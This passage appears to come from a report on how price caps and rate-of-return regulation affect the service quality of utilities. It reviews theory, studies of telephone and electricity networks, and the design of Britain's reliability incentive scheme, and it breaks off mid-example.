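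Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. The estimated improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. It is therefore uncertain whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse.

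The result may not apply to other industries, or even to every reactor. Nobody can measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe directly, so Hausman assumed that it rises and falls with the frequency of smaller incidents. A plant that is about to close has few future profits to protect, which gives its owner less reason to keep it safe. The law also limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so they do not bear its full cost. Hausman therefore stresses the need for a strict safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. The threat of closure also makes poor safety expensive for the owner. These reactors also moved into a competitive market, not to a price cap. A local electricity network under a cap may lose very little revenue when a street loses power for a few hours.

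### Poles and trees

A bias towards capital can make a service less reliable if it draws money or attention away from maintenance. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl caused about 2.7 million power outages in and around Houston, and more than a million customers still had no power four days later. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024), a commentary on the storm, points out that the local network company could earn a return by replacing wooden poles with metal ones, but not by trimming the trees that might fall on its lines. The California utility PG&E faces a similar choice between trimming trees and burying its lines. The commentary doesn't establish that the Houston company trimmed too few trees, or that metal poles would have been a waste. But the incentive it describes could lead the same company to spend too much on poles and too little on tree trimming, a problem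 that the usual complaint about gold-plating misses.

The best-supported claim about rate-of-return regulation is that it biases companies towards capital. The evidence from scrubbers and allowed returns is much stronger than the evidence Joskow had when he dismissed the theory in 2008, although the effect on total investment appears modest. None of the American studies found that the extra capital produced excessive reliability, and the Australian case is mainly evidence about badly chosen standards. The claim that rate-of-return regulation makes companies operate more safely has the least support, because there is no sign that American reactors became more dangerous without it.

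## Predicting which kinds of quality a firm will neglect

A payment rule rarely affects every kind of quality in the same way, as the example of poles and trees suggests. A regulator can predict much of the difference by asking what the firm gains from each kind of work.

### Quality at a fixed price

The economists Michael Spence (1975) and Eytan Sheshinski (1976) separately modelled how a monopoly chooses quality, and *Regulating Beyond Price*, Ajodhia's 2006 thesis on electricity networks, explains their models. When an unregulated monopoly improves its service, it can raise its price only by as much as the marginal customer, the one closest to not buying, will pay for the improvement. It therefore provides too little quality if customers on average value the improvement more than the marginal customer does, and too much if they value it less.

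Under a fixed price, the firm cannot charge more at all, so better service pays only by attracting extra sales:

firm's gain = (price − cost of serving one more customer) × extra customers − cost of the improvement

The gain to society also includes what the improvement is worth to existing customers. Suppose a water company with 100,000 households could improve its water pressure for £1 million a year. Each household values this at £25 a year, or £2.5 million for all of them. The better service also attracts 500 new households, each of which pays £200 more than it costs to serve. Society would gain about £1.6 million a year, but the company would lose £900,000, so it doesn't improve the pressure. It ignores the £2.5 million because existing customers will stay and pay the same price anyway. Since every improvement is worth something to existing customers, a firm with a fixed price always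 stops improving its service too soon.

Sometimes a firm gains from poor service. If a remote household costs more to serve than it pays, the firm is better off losing it as a customer. A firm that sells rivals access to its network can also gain. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service*, a reference text for regulators, points out that poor access saves the firm money and weakens its competitors.

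The level of the cap also affects reliability. Ajodhia describes a 1994 model by Fraser in which a firm raises reliability if it can pass on enough of a cost increase to protect its profit, but lowers reliability if it must absorb the increase. A regulator that sets X too high may therefore keep prices down but make service less reliable.

### Whether quality depends on capital or effort

Spence also noticed that rate-of-return regulation can partly replace quality regulation where better service requires more equipment, because customers then benefit from the bias towards capital. But in the theoretical model of *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988), rate-of-return regulation lowers quality if the low-quality version of a product needs more capital. Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, found that rate-of-return regulation could also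 give some customers better quality than was socially worthwhile.

In a 2002 model by Kidokoro, switching from rate-of-return regulation to a price cap lowers quality that depends on capital but raises quality that depends on effort. The rise is plausible where good management both saves money and improves service, as when a crew repairs a fault properly the first time. Ajodhia expects price caps to harm electricity networks because their reliability depends mainly on capital. But tree trimming and inspections depend mainly on labour, so a regulator has to look at each kind of work separately.

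Ajodhia also cites three American studies from 1972 to 1982 that found extra reliability cost much more than it was worth. In one, Telson calculated that reliability in New York State ought to fall by a factor of five. These studies are more direct evidence of excessive reliability than the research on scrubbers and allowed returns. However, Ajodhia mainly blames overly strict reliability standards, which were also the main problem in Australia.

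### When tasks compete for attention

Managers and crews have limited time, so paying for one kind of quality can reduce another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks. With two tasks, the worker receives

pay = fixed sum + a₁ × (measured result of task 1) + a₂ × (measured result of task 2)

In the simplest version, an hour of effort adds one unit to the result of either task, and both tasks are equally tiring. The worker then spends time on both only if the bonus for task 1, a₁, equals the bonus for task 2, a₂. Otherwise, the worker earns more by moving an hour to the task with the larger bonus. Economists call this the equal-compensation principle. If the employer cannot measure task 2, a₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for task 1 leads the worker to spend no time on task 2.

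The employer may then do best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a job that is worthless unless the worker gives some attention to the unmeasured task. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and, having no reason to prefer either task, will divide their time as the employer asks. This may explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can more easily specify and check the quality of the work.

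Often the tasks compete only partly. Leaving aside the risk that measurement errors create for the worker, the best bonus for the measured task is then

a₁ = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured task. d is how much effort the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one. If B₁ is £100, B₂ is £150 and d is one-half, the best bonus is £100 − (½ × £150) = £25. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than £100.

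### Dividing 100 crew hours

The same conflict can arise inside a regulated company. Suppose an electricity network has 100 crew hours a week to divide between restoring supply after faults and replacing ageing equipment, and the regulator measures only restoration. Crews do the most valuable jobs first. The first hour of restoration is worth £120 to society, and the value falls by £1 with each further hour. The first hour of replacement is worth £200, and the value falls by £2 with each further hour.

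Even without a reward, the company gains a quarter of these values through lower repair costs, fewer complaints and its engineers' pride in good work. The table shows the allocation that is best for the company if the regulator also pays it for each hour of restoration.

| Payment | Hours restoring supply | Hours replacing equipment | Value of restoration | Value of replacement | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
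| Fixed budget, no reward | 40 | 60 | £4,000 | £8,400 | £12,400 |
| Weak reward, £15 an hour | 60 | 40 | £5,400 | £6,400 | £11,800 |
| Strong reward, £45 an hour | 100 | 0 | £7,000 | £0 | £7,000 |

With the weak reward, the company stops at 60 hours of restoration because at that point the last hour of either job earns it £30. With the strong reward, it does no replacement. The regulator would see the value of restoration rise by 75%, while the total value of the crews' work fell by 44%.

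The fixed budget does best here partly because a reward can only move hours from one job to the other. If the weak reward also added 12 hours of work by cutting idle time, the company would spend 68 hours on restoration and 44 on replacement. This work would be worth about £12,700 in total, slightly more than under the fixed budget. With the same 12 extra hours, the work done under the strong reward would still be worth only about £7,900. A regulator that cannot measure the condition of equipment should therefore weaken the reward for restoring supply, but not necessarily abolish it.

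Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The network company could pay one crew bonuses for restoring supply and another a fixed wage for replacing equipment. This would help only if the regulator also stopped the company from moving staff out of the crew that replaces equipment.

Ownership gives a regulated firm less incentive to maintain its equipment than it gives other firms, because the asset base does not reflect the equipment's condition. Owners usually lose money when they let their equipment deteriorate, but two water mains of the same age and original cost bring in the same revenue, even if one is about to burst.

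### Quality that nobody can prove

Sometimes a regulator can see that service is poor but cannot prove it to a court, so it cannot enforce a penalty. Laffont and Tirole (1991) analysed this problem in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*. They distinguish search goods, whose quality customers can judge before buying, from experience goods, whose quality customers discover only afterwards. Better quality raises sales of a search good, so the regulator can encourage quality by rewarding the firm for higher sales. Current sales of an experience good do not reflect its quality, so the regulator can influence quality only through the share of costs it reimburses.

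*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) summarises Laffont and Tirole's argument that stronger incentives to cut costs lower both costs and quality. A regulator that cares about quality it cannot prove should therefore reimburse more of the firm's costs, even though the firm will waste more. Pipeline safety is even harder to judge than the quality of an experience good, because customers may use gas for decades without learning whether the pipe was safe.

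Hart and colleagues model governments that hire private contractors, but they point out that any regulatory policy is in effect an incomplete contract. The contractor can cut costs in ways that reduce quality without breaking the contract. Suppose a change saves £100,000, takes managers £30,000 worth of effort to devise, and makes the service worth £80,000 less to the public. The contractor gains £70,000 and goes ahead, although society loses £10,000. If c(e) is the saving from effort e and b(e) is the damage to quality, the contractor keeps looking for savings until c′(e) = 1. Society would be best off if it stopped sooner, when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

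In this model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Quality can rise because a private contractor can negotiate a higher price for improvements it devises, and it usually keeps more of the gain than a public employee would. A regulated firm has the same reason to innovate only if the regulator is willing to pay for improvements.

Hart and colleagues' evidence from prisons is suggestive, but it comes from very few cases. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three highly, and differences in how they recorded injuries may explain part of the gap. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract allowed it to hire guards who had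 previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training rules, which the government had failed to enforce.

### What protects unrewarded quality

Firms maintain some kinds of quality even when regulators don't reward them. Reputation protects quality in many markets, but it works poorly for a monopoly. As Orosel (2011) explains, Klein and Leffler showed in 1981 that a firm will keep its quality high if its price is far enough above cost that it would lose more from customers leaving than it would save by cheating them. A monopoly has less to fear because its customers have no other supplier. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* reports a laboratory experiment in which buyers could see each seller's past behavior. Monopolists still charged high prices for low quality, while markets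 with four sellers had low prices and high quality. Reputation may matter more to a monopoly that also sells other products in competitive markets, as Ajodhia notes, but only for faults that customers can see.

Liability can protect people who are not customers if the firm can pay. Suppose a company worth £1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does £5 billion of harm. The expected harm is £50 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only £10 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It would refuse to spend £20 million a year to remove the risk, although doing so would make society £30 million better off. Victims must also prove what caused the harm. Written procedures can help them, and Hart and colleagues suggest that a prison's manual allows inmates to sue when staff break its rules.

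The crews in the example do some replacement work without a reward because of professional norms. But engineers cannot replace equipment if managers send all the crews to restore supply. Outside accreditation can strengthen norms, though it may check paperwork more than results. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and most required written procedures rather than specifying outcomes.

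Repeated price reviews give a regulator more influence, because a firm that neglects quality now may get worse terms later. According to Sappington, New York's main telephone company could extend its 1995 price plan by two years only if its service quality passed set thresholds and its prices were low enough. A regulator can impose worse terms at the next review even when it could not prove neglect in court. But the threat is weak if the damage appears only after the next review. At a discount rate of 7%, a cable failure that will cost the company £100 in 15 years is equivalent to a loss of £36 today. With five-year caps, two or three reviews would pass before the failure, and later customers might pay for part of the repair.

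### A checklist for regulators

For each kind of work, a regulator can start by asking how the firm's profit before the next review would change if the firm did a tenth less of it. Under a price cap, the firm saves money by cutting almost any work. Under rate-of-return regulation with a generous return, it has more reason to cut labour than equipment. Neglect is most likely where the firm gains from doing less and the answer to one or more of these questions is yes:

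- Is the harm delayed? A network can postpone replacing old cables for years before power cuts increase.
- Is the harm rare? A company that skips inspections of an emergency valve will probably get through the next price review without an accident.
- Is the harm hard to attribute? When a storm brings down an old pole, the company can blame the weather.
- Does the harm fall on people who are not customers? A fire that starts at a power line may burn homes that another company supplies.

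Answering customers' calls raises none of these concerns, while inspecting a gas pipeline near homes may raise all four. The same payment rule can therefore improve one kind of service and harm another. American telephone companies provide some evidence. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, reviewed studies of states' moves away from rate-of-return regulation and concluded that some aspects of service appeared to improve while others got worse.

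## Testing whether price caps lower quality: telephone and electricity studies

Sappington drew on comparisons of American states that changed their payment rule at different times, and found that some aspects of telephone service improved while others got worse. Britain had no such comparison when MPs first argued about price caps and quality in 1987.

### The dispute over British Telecom

BT had been under the RPI−X cap for about three years when public complaints about its service peaked. In January 1987 about 117,000 telephone engineers went on strike over pay, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) warned that repairs to most of the country's lines could stop. In October a speaker in the House of Lords cited a "very adverse report" from the regulator, Oftel (Hansard, 1987). Eight days later an opposition MP told the Commons that BT's poor performance was a direct result of privatisation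 "and nothing else". The minister, Kenneth Clarke, agreed that the service was not good enough but called the strike the biggest single cause of that year's troubles (Hansard, 1987).

Evidence on whether BT's service worsened after privatisation was mixed. *Ownership, Competition and Productivity Growth* (Foreman-Peck, 1989) cites Oftel's finding that service, as far as it could be measured objectively, had not deteriorated after privatisation until the strike. But the share of customers who rated BT as efficient fell from eight in ten in 1983 to seven in ten a few years later. Few people could check either claim, because most of the industry's data series had stopped between 1981 and 1984, just as its ownership, competitors and price rule were changing. BT only began to bring back regular quality statistics in 1987.

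Payphones were the clearest failure. Noam, in *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*, reports that Oftel's first survey found half of them out of order. The share had fallen to 23% by the end of 1987 and to below 10% by mid-1988. The price cap had not changed, so it evidently did not prevent a large improvement. But by then Oftel was surveying payphones jointly with BT every month and had confirmed that a rival, Mercury, could install its own, as Tech Monitor reported. Either could explain the improvement.

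Noam also compares BT with New York's main telephone company. In 1988 BT filled 62% of orders for service within eight working days, while the New York company filled about 92% within five. BT received 0.22 complaints per line and the New York company 0.04. These gaps are not evidence against price caps, because BT had inherited antiquated equipment from its years as a state monopoly. A useful test has to compare how service changed after a company moved to a price cap with how it would have changed otherwise.

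### How researchers build a comparison

Suppose a state adopts a price cap in 1995, and the average repair time falls from 24 hours to 22. The cap seems to have helped. But if repair times in a similar state that kept rate-of-return regulation fell from 24 hours to 20 over the same years, the estimate becomes

effect of the cap = (22 − 24) − (20 − 24) = +2 hours

The cap now appears to have slowed repairs. Researchers usually apply this idea to panel data, which cover many states or companies over many years. They control for fixed differences between states, changes that affected every state, and measured conditions such as the age of the equipment.

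American telephone regulation suited this method because states changed their rules at different times. Abel (2000), in *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, counts 4 state commissions using price caps in 1990, 22 in 1995 and 37 in 1999. Federal price caps are harder to study because they leave no group of states without the cap for comparison. Local companies' charges for connecting interstate calls came under a federal cap in 1991, and the overall quality of that service fell over the next nine years, but it might have fallen without the cap.

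Even a good panel study can give a misleading estimate of a price cap's effect, because states choose their rules, often after bargaining with the company. Abel notes that many companies lobbied for price caps. A company that knows it can cut costs easily has the most to gain from a cap, and it might have improved its service under any rule. A state may also change its rule after an unusually bad year, when some recovery is likely even without the change.

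Competition also makes the effect of price caps hard to isolate. The number of commissions using price caps rose from 22 to 31 in 1996, the year Congress opened local telephone markets to rivals. Researchers can control for competition, but Abel reports that fewer rivals entered markets under price caps. If a cap discourages rivals and service suffers as a result, a study that controls for competition will miss that part of the harm.

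### Penalties in New York

Rate-of-return regulation had not guaranteed good telephone service either. Around 1970, service in New York City became so bad that the *New York Times* called it "miserable". Noam blames underestimated demand, maintenance problems and a shortage of skilled staff. The state commission responded in 1972 with strict standards and the first American plan that automatically linked poor service to customers' bills. If an exchange's score stayed in the lowest band for three months running, its customers received rebates of up to 20%.

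The company paid about $200,000 in rebates in 1972 and nothing in later years. In early 1989, four of its 654 exchanges had spent three consecutive months in the lowest band. The rebates may have prevented very bad service, but they gave the company no reason to improve an exchange already above the threshold. New York's later price-cap plan had much larger penalties, and the $46.1 million fine of 1996 was about 230 times the 1972 rebates. The fine shows that the company missed its targets, but not that it would have met them under rate-of-return regulation.

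Noam proposed putting quality into the price formula itself:

price change = inflation − productivity growth + N × (quality score − target)

The score is a weighted average of how far the company is above or below each service standard, and N sets the strength of the incentive. Suppose one standard is to repair 90% of faults within a day, and the company repairs 81%, which is 10% below the standard. If this standard has a weight of 0.4 and the company exactly meets all the others, the score is −0.04. With inflation of 5%, productivity growth of 3%, a target of zero and an N of 0.5, prices stay level instead of rising by 2%. Noam warned that if the list of standards were too short, companies would concentrate on those standards and neglect other aspects of service.

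Elsewhere, consumer groups argued that price caps had lowered quality. One such group, TURN, said in a case before the California Public Utilities Commission that the state's incentive plan encouraged the telephone company to save money at the expense of service. Abel's review of the statistical research found the evidence mixed, with fewer customer complaints under price caps but longer repair times.

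### What changed for telephone customers

The most detailed study, *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004), used data on American telephone companies from 1991 to 2002 to compare rate-of-return regulation with price caps and with earnings sharing. Under the two newer rules, companies installed lines faster, received fewer reports of faults and had more satisfied customers. But they kept fewer of their installation commitments and took longer to fix reported faults.

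To separate the effect of the rule from states' reasons for choosing it, they first predicted each state's rule from its politics and institutions, including the governor's party and share of the vote, the size of the commission's staff, and whether its members were elected or appointed. They then compared service quality under the predicted rules. This method works only if the predictors affect telephone service only through the choice of rule, which is doubtful for some of them. A commission with more staff can also supervise repairs more closely, and poor service can itself lead a commission to add staff. New York raised its telecommunications staff from 25 to 95 because service had collapsed.

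Ai, Martinez and Sappington's *Technical Appendix* gives the estimates without this correction. They are only a rough guide to the size of the effects, but they cover every measure in the study. The effect of each rule depends on how much local competition the company faced. For the time a household waited for a new line, the effect of a price cap at the average level of competition was

−1.345 + (2.830 × 0.1918) = −0.80 days

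The first number is the effect where there is no competition, the second is the change in that effect as competition increases, and 0.1918 is the average of the competition measure. The same calculation for other measures of household service gives the following results.

| Change compared with rate-of-return regulation | Price cap | Earnings sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a new line | −0.8 days | −0.6 days |
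| First reports of a fault, per 1,000 lines | −24 | −38 |
| Complaints to regulators, per 100,000 lines | −9 | +4 |
| Missed installation commitments, per 1,000 | +3 | +8 |
| Time to fix a reported fault | +2.0 hours | +5.1 hours |

The increase in missed commitments is small in absolute terms. Companies kept almost 99% of their commitments to households on average, so a price cap raised the number they missed from about 12 to 15 in 1,000. Part of the increase could come from companies promising earlier dates. A company that offers to connect a line tomorrow will miss more deadlines than one that offers next week, even if its customers wait less.

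The repair results are more puzzling. Where there was no local competition, households waited about as long for repairs under a price cap as under rate-of-return regulation. As competition grew, repairs became faster under rate-of-return regulation but hardly changed under price caps, which accounts for the two-hour gap. Despite the longer wait, households under price caps were slightly less likely to be dissatisfied with repairs. If 10% of households were dissatisfied under rate-of-return regulation, the estimates imply about 9% under a price cap. Perhaps customers cared more about having fewer faults, or about how the company treated them, than about waiting two more hours.

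One of the study's two merger variables was associated with more than six extra hours of repair time, three times the estimated effect of a price cap on repair time for households. The attacks of 11 September 2001 added nearly 48 hours to the average length of a telephone switch failure in the affected data. Companies under price caps had about 3 fewer switch failures a year per 100 switches, but it is unclear from the study whether their failures lasted longer. A single disaster can outweigh a decade of ordinary failures, so a panel like this one provides little evidence about how a payment rule affects the worst events.

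### Electricity under incentive plans

The best-known American study of electricity offers clearer evidence of a decline. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) measured how often and for how long utilities' customers lost power between 1993 and 1999, when some utilities had moved from rate-of-return regulation to price ceilings or similar plans and others had not. According to Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, the study found that reliability got worse under incentive plans without adequate quality controls, but improved where the regulator also set quality standards backed by rewards or penalties.

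Maintenance spending is a plausible explanation. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found that utilities that spent more on maintenance had shorter interruptions, and they found weak evidence that quality standards led utilities to spend more. A penalty for long interruptions makes cutting maintenance less profitable.

The study recorded only whether a utility had quality standards, not how strict they were or how much money was at stake, so it cannot show how large a penalty needs to be. The utilities also did not face a pure price cap, because American plans for electricity distribution have always mixed caps with cost recovery. If reliability fell even under these weaker incentives, a stricter cap without quality standards might reduce it further. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reports that reliability also declined in Ontario over ten years of incentive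 regulation, though a decline in a single province could have other causes.

### Adding quality incentives in Latin America

Many regulators have since added quality incentives. Weiss and colleagues studied 143 electricity distributors in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries from 2003 to 2019. The new rules mostly limited interruptions and made companies that exceeded the limits pay penalties or compensate customers. After the rules took effect, customers' time without power fell on average by about 40%, from 40.8 hours a year to 24.1, and the number of interruptions fell by 45%, from 29.7 a year to 16.2.

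Those averages conceal very different results. The table covers the seven countries with figures for both periods.

| Country | Year of main quality rule | Hours without power, before | Hours without power, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 2008 | 130.0 | 32.9 |
| Ecuador | 2018 | 104.4 | 14.1 |
| El Salvador | 2014 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| Dominican Republic | 2012 | 128.5 | 115.7 |
| Brazil | 2009 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
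| Costa Rica | 2015 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Panama | 2013 | 22.8 | 43.6 |

Brazil had 63 of the 143 companies, but the time its customers spent without power barely changed. In Panama, that time nearly doubled. Ecuador's large fall in outage time is hard to interpret because its rule dates from 2018 and the data end in 2019. Its "before" figure is an average over about 15 years, and service may have improved long before the rule took effect. The overall averages also include Peru only after its rule took effect and Chile only before its rule did.

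Weiss and colleagues tried to account for the possibility that countries adopted quality rules because their service was bad. They predicted each country's adoption from its number of electricity customers, and estimated that the rules reduced the time without power by about 18 hours a year. This assumes that the number of customers affects reliability only through regulation, but a growing customer base also brings a company more revenue and new lines, which could change reliability directly. The estimates also vary a lot, and a version that did not allow for fixed differences between companies gave a reduction of 78 hours, almost twice the average time without power before the rules.

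The preferred version also associates the publication of companies' performance figures with 23 more hours without power, which would be a surprising effect. Weiss and colleagues suggest that publication may weaken the incentive to improve. A simpler explanation is that regulators that publish the figures also record more interruptions. The study makes it likely that quality incentives helped in some countries, but 40% is not a dependable estimate of their effect.

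### How an Italian company responded to rewards and penalties

Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, had better data on how a company responds to such payments. They studied 115 local areas run by Enel Distribuzione, which distributed 86% of Italy's electricity, from 2004 to 2009. Each year the regulator set a target for the average minutes without supply in each district. If H is the average demand of households in kilowatts and B is the average demand of other customers, then

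annual payment = (target minutes − actual minutes) × (€0.18 × H + €0.36 × B)

In a district where H and B are both 10,000 kilowatts, each minute is worth €5,400, so the company gains or loses €54,000 if it beats or misses the target by ten minutes. The two rates came from a survey of what customers would pay for better service. Targets became stricter each year, especially in districts with poor service. They excluded interruptions outside the company's control, such as those from extreme weather.

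Past payments helped predict how much Enel later invested in an area, but past investment did not help predict payments. In areas with the worst service, Enel invested more after penalties. Doubling the average penalty was associated with a rise in annual investment from 5.8% to about 6.2% of the value of existing assets. In areas with the best service, Enel invested more after larger rewards. In areas with average service, neither penalties nor rewards made a detectable difference.

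The scheme might have led Enel to invest in average areas even though the previous year's payments there were close to zero. The test measures whether last year's payment affected this year's investment, but an incentive works mainly through the payments a company expects. Saving another minute is worth the same €5,400 whether a district is just above or just below its target. The study could not check this because every district was under the scheme, which left no comparison group without incentives.

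Cambini and colleagues found no clear effect on running costs. Their data combined preventive maintenance with emergency repairs, so a rise in one could have hidden a fall in the other. The price rules also gave Enel a reason to prefer investment, because running costs were under a price cap while customers repaid the cost of new assets plus a return of about 7%. Under such rules, a quality payment may lead a company to buy automatic switches when a better maintenance crew would cost less.

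Other studies of Italy disagree about how much effect the incentives had. Weiss and colleagues cite Ajodhia, Lo Schiavo and Malaman, who found that interruptions became significantly shorter and less frequent between 2000 and 2003, after the scheme began. They also cite Cambini, Croce and Fumagalli, who found no significant change in companies' behaviour after the incentives began.

### How well the multitask theory fits

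The telephone results make sense if companies focused on work that increased their profits. Installing a new line faster lets the company start collecting the monthly charge sooner, and a network with fewer faults needs fewer repair crews. But fixing a fault a few hours sooner brings in little extra revenue from a customer who would have stayed anyway.

However, this does not quite fit the multitask theory, which predicts that firms will neglect unmeasured tasks in favour of those that are measured and rewarded. Regulators collected figures on both installation and repairs. The results for earnings sharing are a bigger problem for the theory. Earnings sharing has less incentive power than a plain price cap, so it should give companies less reason to neglect repairs, yet the estimated repair delay was more than twice as long. Either something else about the states with earnings sharing slowed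 repairs, or incentive power was not the main cause.

The electricity studies fit the prediction better than the telephone studies, since reliability fell under incentive plans without quality controls and improved under plans that had them. But no one has shown that paying for reliability made these companies neglect something else. Italy's scheme could have provided a test. Until 2008 it paid only for reducing the length of interruptions of more than three minutes, so Enel had no direct reward for preventing shorter ones. Cambini and colleagues did not test whether short interruptions became more common.

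The most serious gap is that none of the studies recorded the condition of the network. They measured the services that customers noticed, which are the ones a company has most reason to protect. The periods studied were also short compared with the life of the equipment. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka's data cover seven years and the telephone data cover twelve, while a power cable can last for 40.

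## Paying for reliability: British electricity distribution and the interruptions scheme

Since April 2002, the revenue of each British electricity distribution company has depended partly on how often and for how long its customers lose power. Average figures give no sign that reliability fell in the 1990s, although a common account is that the price cap made local networks less reliable after privatisation in 1990 and that the regulator repaired the damage by paying companies for quality.

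### Reliability before the scheme

Giannakis, Jamasb and Pollitt (2003), in *Benchmarking and Incentive Regulation of Quality of Service*, report that interruptions fell from 87.3 to 85.8 per 100 customers between 1995 and 2000. Time lost to planned power cuts, which let crews work safely, fell from 16.3 to 9.4 minutes per customer. Time lost to faults also fell, but by less. The companies cut their operating costs by nearly 30% in real terms between privatisation and 2002.

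These figures are better evidence against a large decline in reliability than for an improvement. Interruptions fell by less than 2%, and the companies' records were too poor to detect so small a change. Planned power cuts fell much more, but this is harder to interpret because a company can reduce them by organising its work better or by doing less maintenance.

In the 1990s the companies also faced quality standards alongside price caps, so the decade does not show the effect of a cap alone. From 1990 a company had to compensate customers when it broke any of ten guaranteed standards, and it had to meet "overall standards" for its whole network. The regulator tightened both during the decade. Giannakis and colleagues point out that there is no direct evidence of how well these rules worked. All the companies came under price caps at about the same time, so there is no group without a cap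 for comparison.

National averages can also hide poor service to a few people. If ten of 100 customers lose power eight times each and the rest never do, the company records 80 interruptions, the same as if 80 customers had each lost power once. Ofgem planned a separate standard for customers with repeated interruptions, and in 2000 it was still considering whether companies needed stronger incentives to help one another after storms. It had no figures showing that repeated interruptions or cooperation after storms had become worse under the price cap.

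### The regulator's case

Ofgem's consultation paper *Information and incentives project* (January 2001) credited RPI−X with improving quality as well as lowering prices. However, it said companies had no specific financial incentive to meet their quality targets. At the 1999 price review, Ofgem had raised or lowered companies' revenues by up to 1.25% according to their past performance, but companies could not count on a regular payment for each improvement between reviews.

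Ofgem worried that companies might let service deteriorate to increase their profits. It also worried that a return above the cost of capital might lead them to invest more than they needed to. A payment for reliability could in principle help with both problems by making an improvement profitable only if it was worth its cost.

The other problem was inaccurate data. PB Power, an engineering firm working for the regulator, estimated that companies' reported performance might be out by as much as 30%, according to Ofgem's *Information and incentives project* (2000). Differences in definitions alone could cause errors of up to 15%. Some companies started timing a power cut only after a second or third customer had called. Many did not know exactly which customers were connected to which circuit, so they estimated how many had lost power.

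An error of that size would have made financial incentives close to arbitrary. For a company that reported 70 minutes lost per customer, a 30% error would be 21 minutes, worth £4.4 million a year at the rate Ofgem later set for Eastern Electricity. A company could have gained more by correcting its records in its own favour than by repairing its network.

### Defining and measuring an interruption

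Ofgem first raised the minimum length of a power cut that would count from one minute to three. This rewarded companies for installing automatic switches that restored some customers' power in between one and three minutes. It also meant that a factory could suffer frequent two-minute power cuts without affecting the distribution company's revenue. Ofgem promised to monitor short interruptions separately. Companies still receive no reward or penalty for them under the current rules, although Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance* (2025) requires companies to report them for possible use in an incentive after 2028.

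Under the scheme, a power cut starts when the company first learns of it, so any time without power before then does not count against the company. Under the current rules, if the only sign of a power cut is an alert from one home's smart meter during the night, the clock starts at 8 a.m. or when the company and the customer make contact, whichever is earlier. A second loss of supply within three hours of restoration normally counts as part of the same interruption.

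Ofgem then required companies to measure both interruptions and minutes lost with at least 95% accuracy from April 2002. An overall standard could still conceal bad records of faults on low-voltage circuits, the last stretch of the network before the customer. Suppose that 80% of a company's lost minutes come from high-voltage faults, which it measures with 98% accuracy. It could then meet the overall standard with low-voltage records that were only 83% accurate:

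(0.98 × 0.80) + (0.83 × 0.20) = 0.95

Ofgem therefore set a separate minimum of 90% for low-voltage faults. It expected most companies to need a computer model linking each customer to a circuit. This would cost about £0.5 million per company, plus 50p per customer to fill the model with reliable data. An independent auditor would check the results. A company that reported badly could face an adjustment to its incentive payments or, in serious cases, a fine for breaking its licence.

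### Setting the targets and payments

Ofgem's *Information and incentives project* (December 2001) set out the final design. Each company already had targets for 2004/05, which Ofgem had set by taking the trend in the company's past performance and requiring an improvement. Differences between the networks made the targets vary greatly. After revision, the target was 30.7 interruptions per 100 customers for London and 152.8 for South Wales.

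Ofgem had to revise the targets because better records made reliability look worse. Southern Electric's target rose from 55 to 85.5 minutes lost per customer, almost entirely because of its new measurement system. Ofgem meant the revised targets to be as demanding as the old ones, but it had to rely partly on companies' estimates of how much the new systems would change their figures. A company that overestimated the change would have received an easier target.

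For 2002/03 and 2003/04, a company that had not yet reached its final target only had to match its 2001/02 performance, and one that had already beaten the target could slip back to it without penalty. British Gas Trading, an electricity supplier that paid the distribution companies' charges, objected that they might scale back their improvement programmes. Ofgem thought this unlikely because improvements take time to affect performance.

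Ofgem next put a price on each interruption and each minute of lost supply. It chose the rates so that every company would reach its maximum penalty after missing its target by the same percentage. This spread the financial risk evenly, but the price of a minute did not match what customers would pay to avoid losing it. Ofgem left the task of valuing minutes that way to the next price review.

Once the scheme was fully in force, the maximum annual penalty was 1.75% of revenue, with 1.25% for minutes lost and 0.5% for interruptions. Ofgem set the larger penalty for minutes lost because it thought companies could do more to reduce them within three years. A company can shorten power cuts fairly quickly by sending out crews faster or installing switches, while preventing faults may require it to replace old equipment. Up to another 0.25% of revenue depended on how companies handled telephone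 calls.

### One company's payment

Eastern Electricity had a 2004/05 target of 71.6 interruptions per 100 customers and 67.7 minutes lost per customer. If it missed both, its penalty in millions of pounds, before any limit, was

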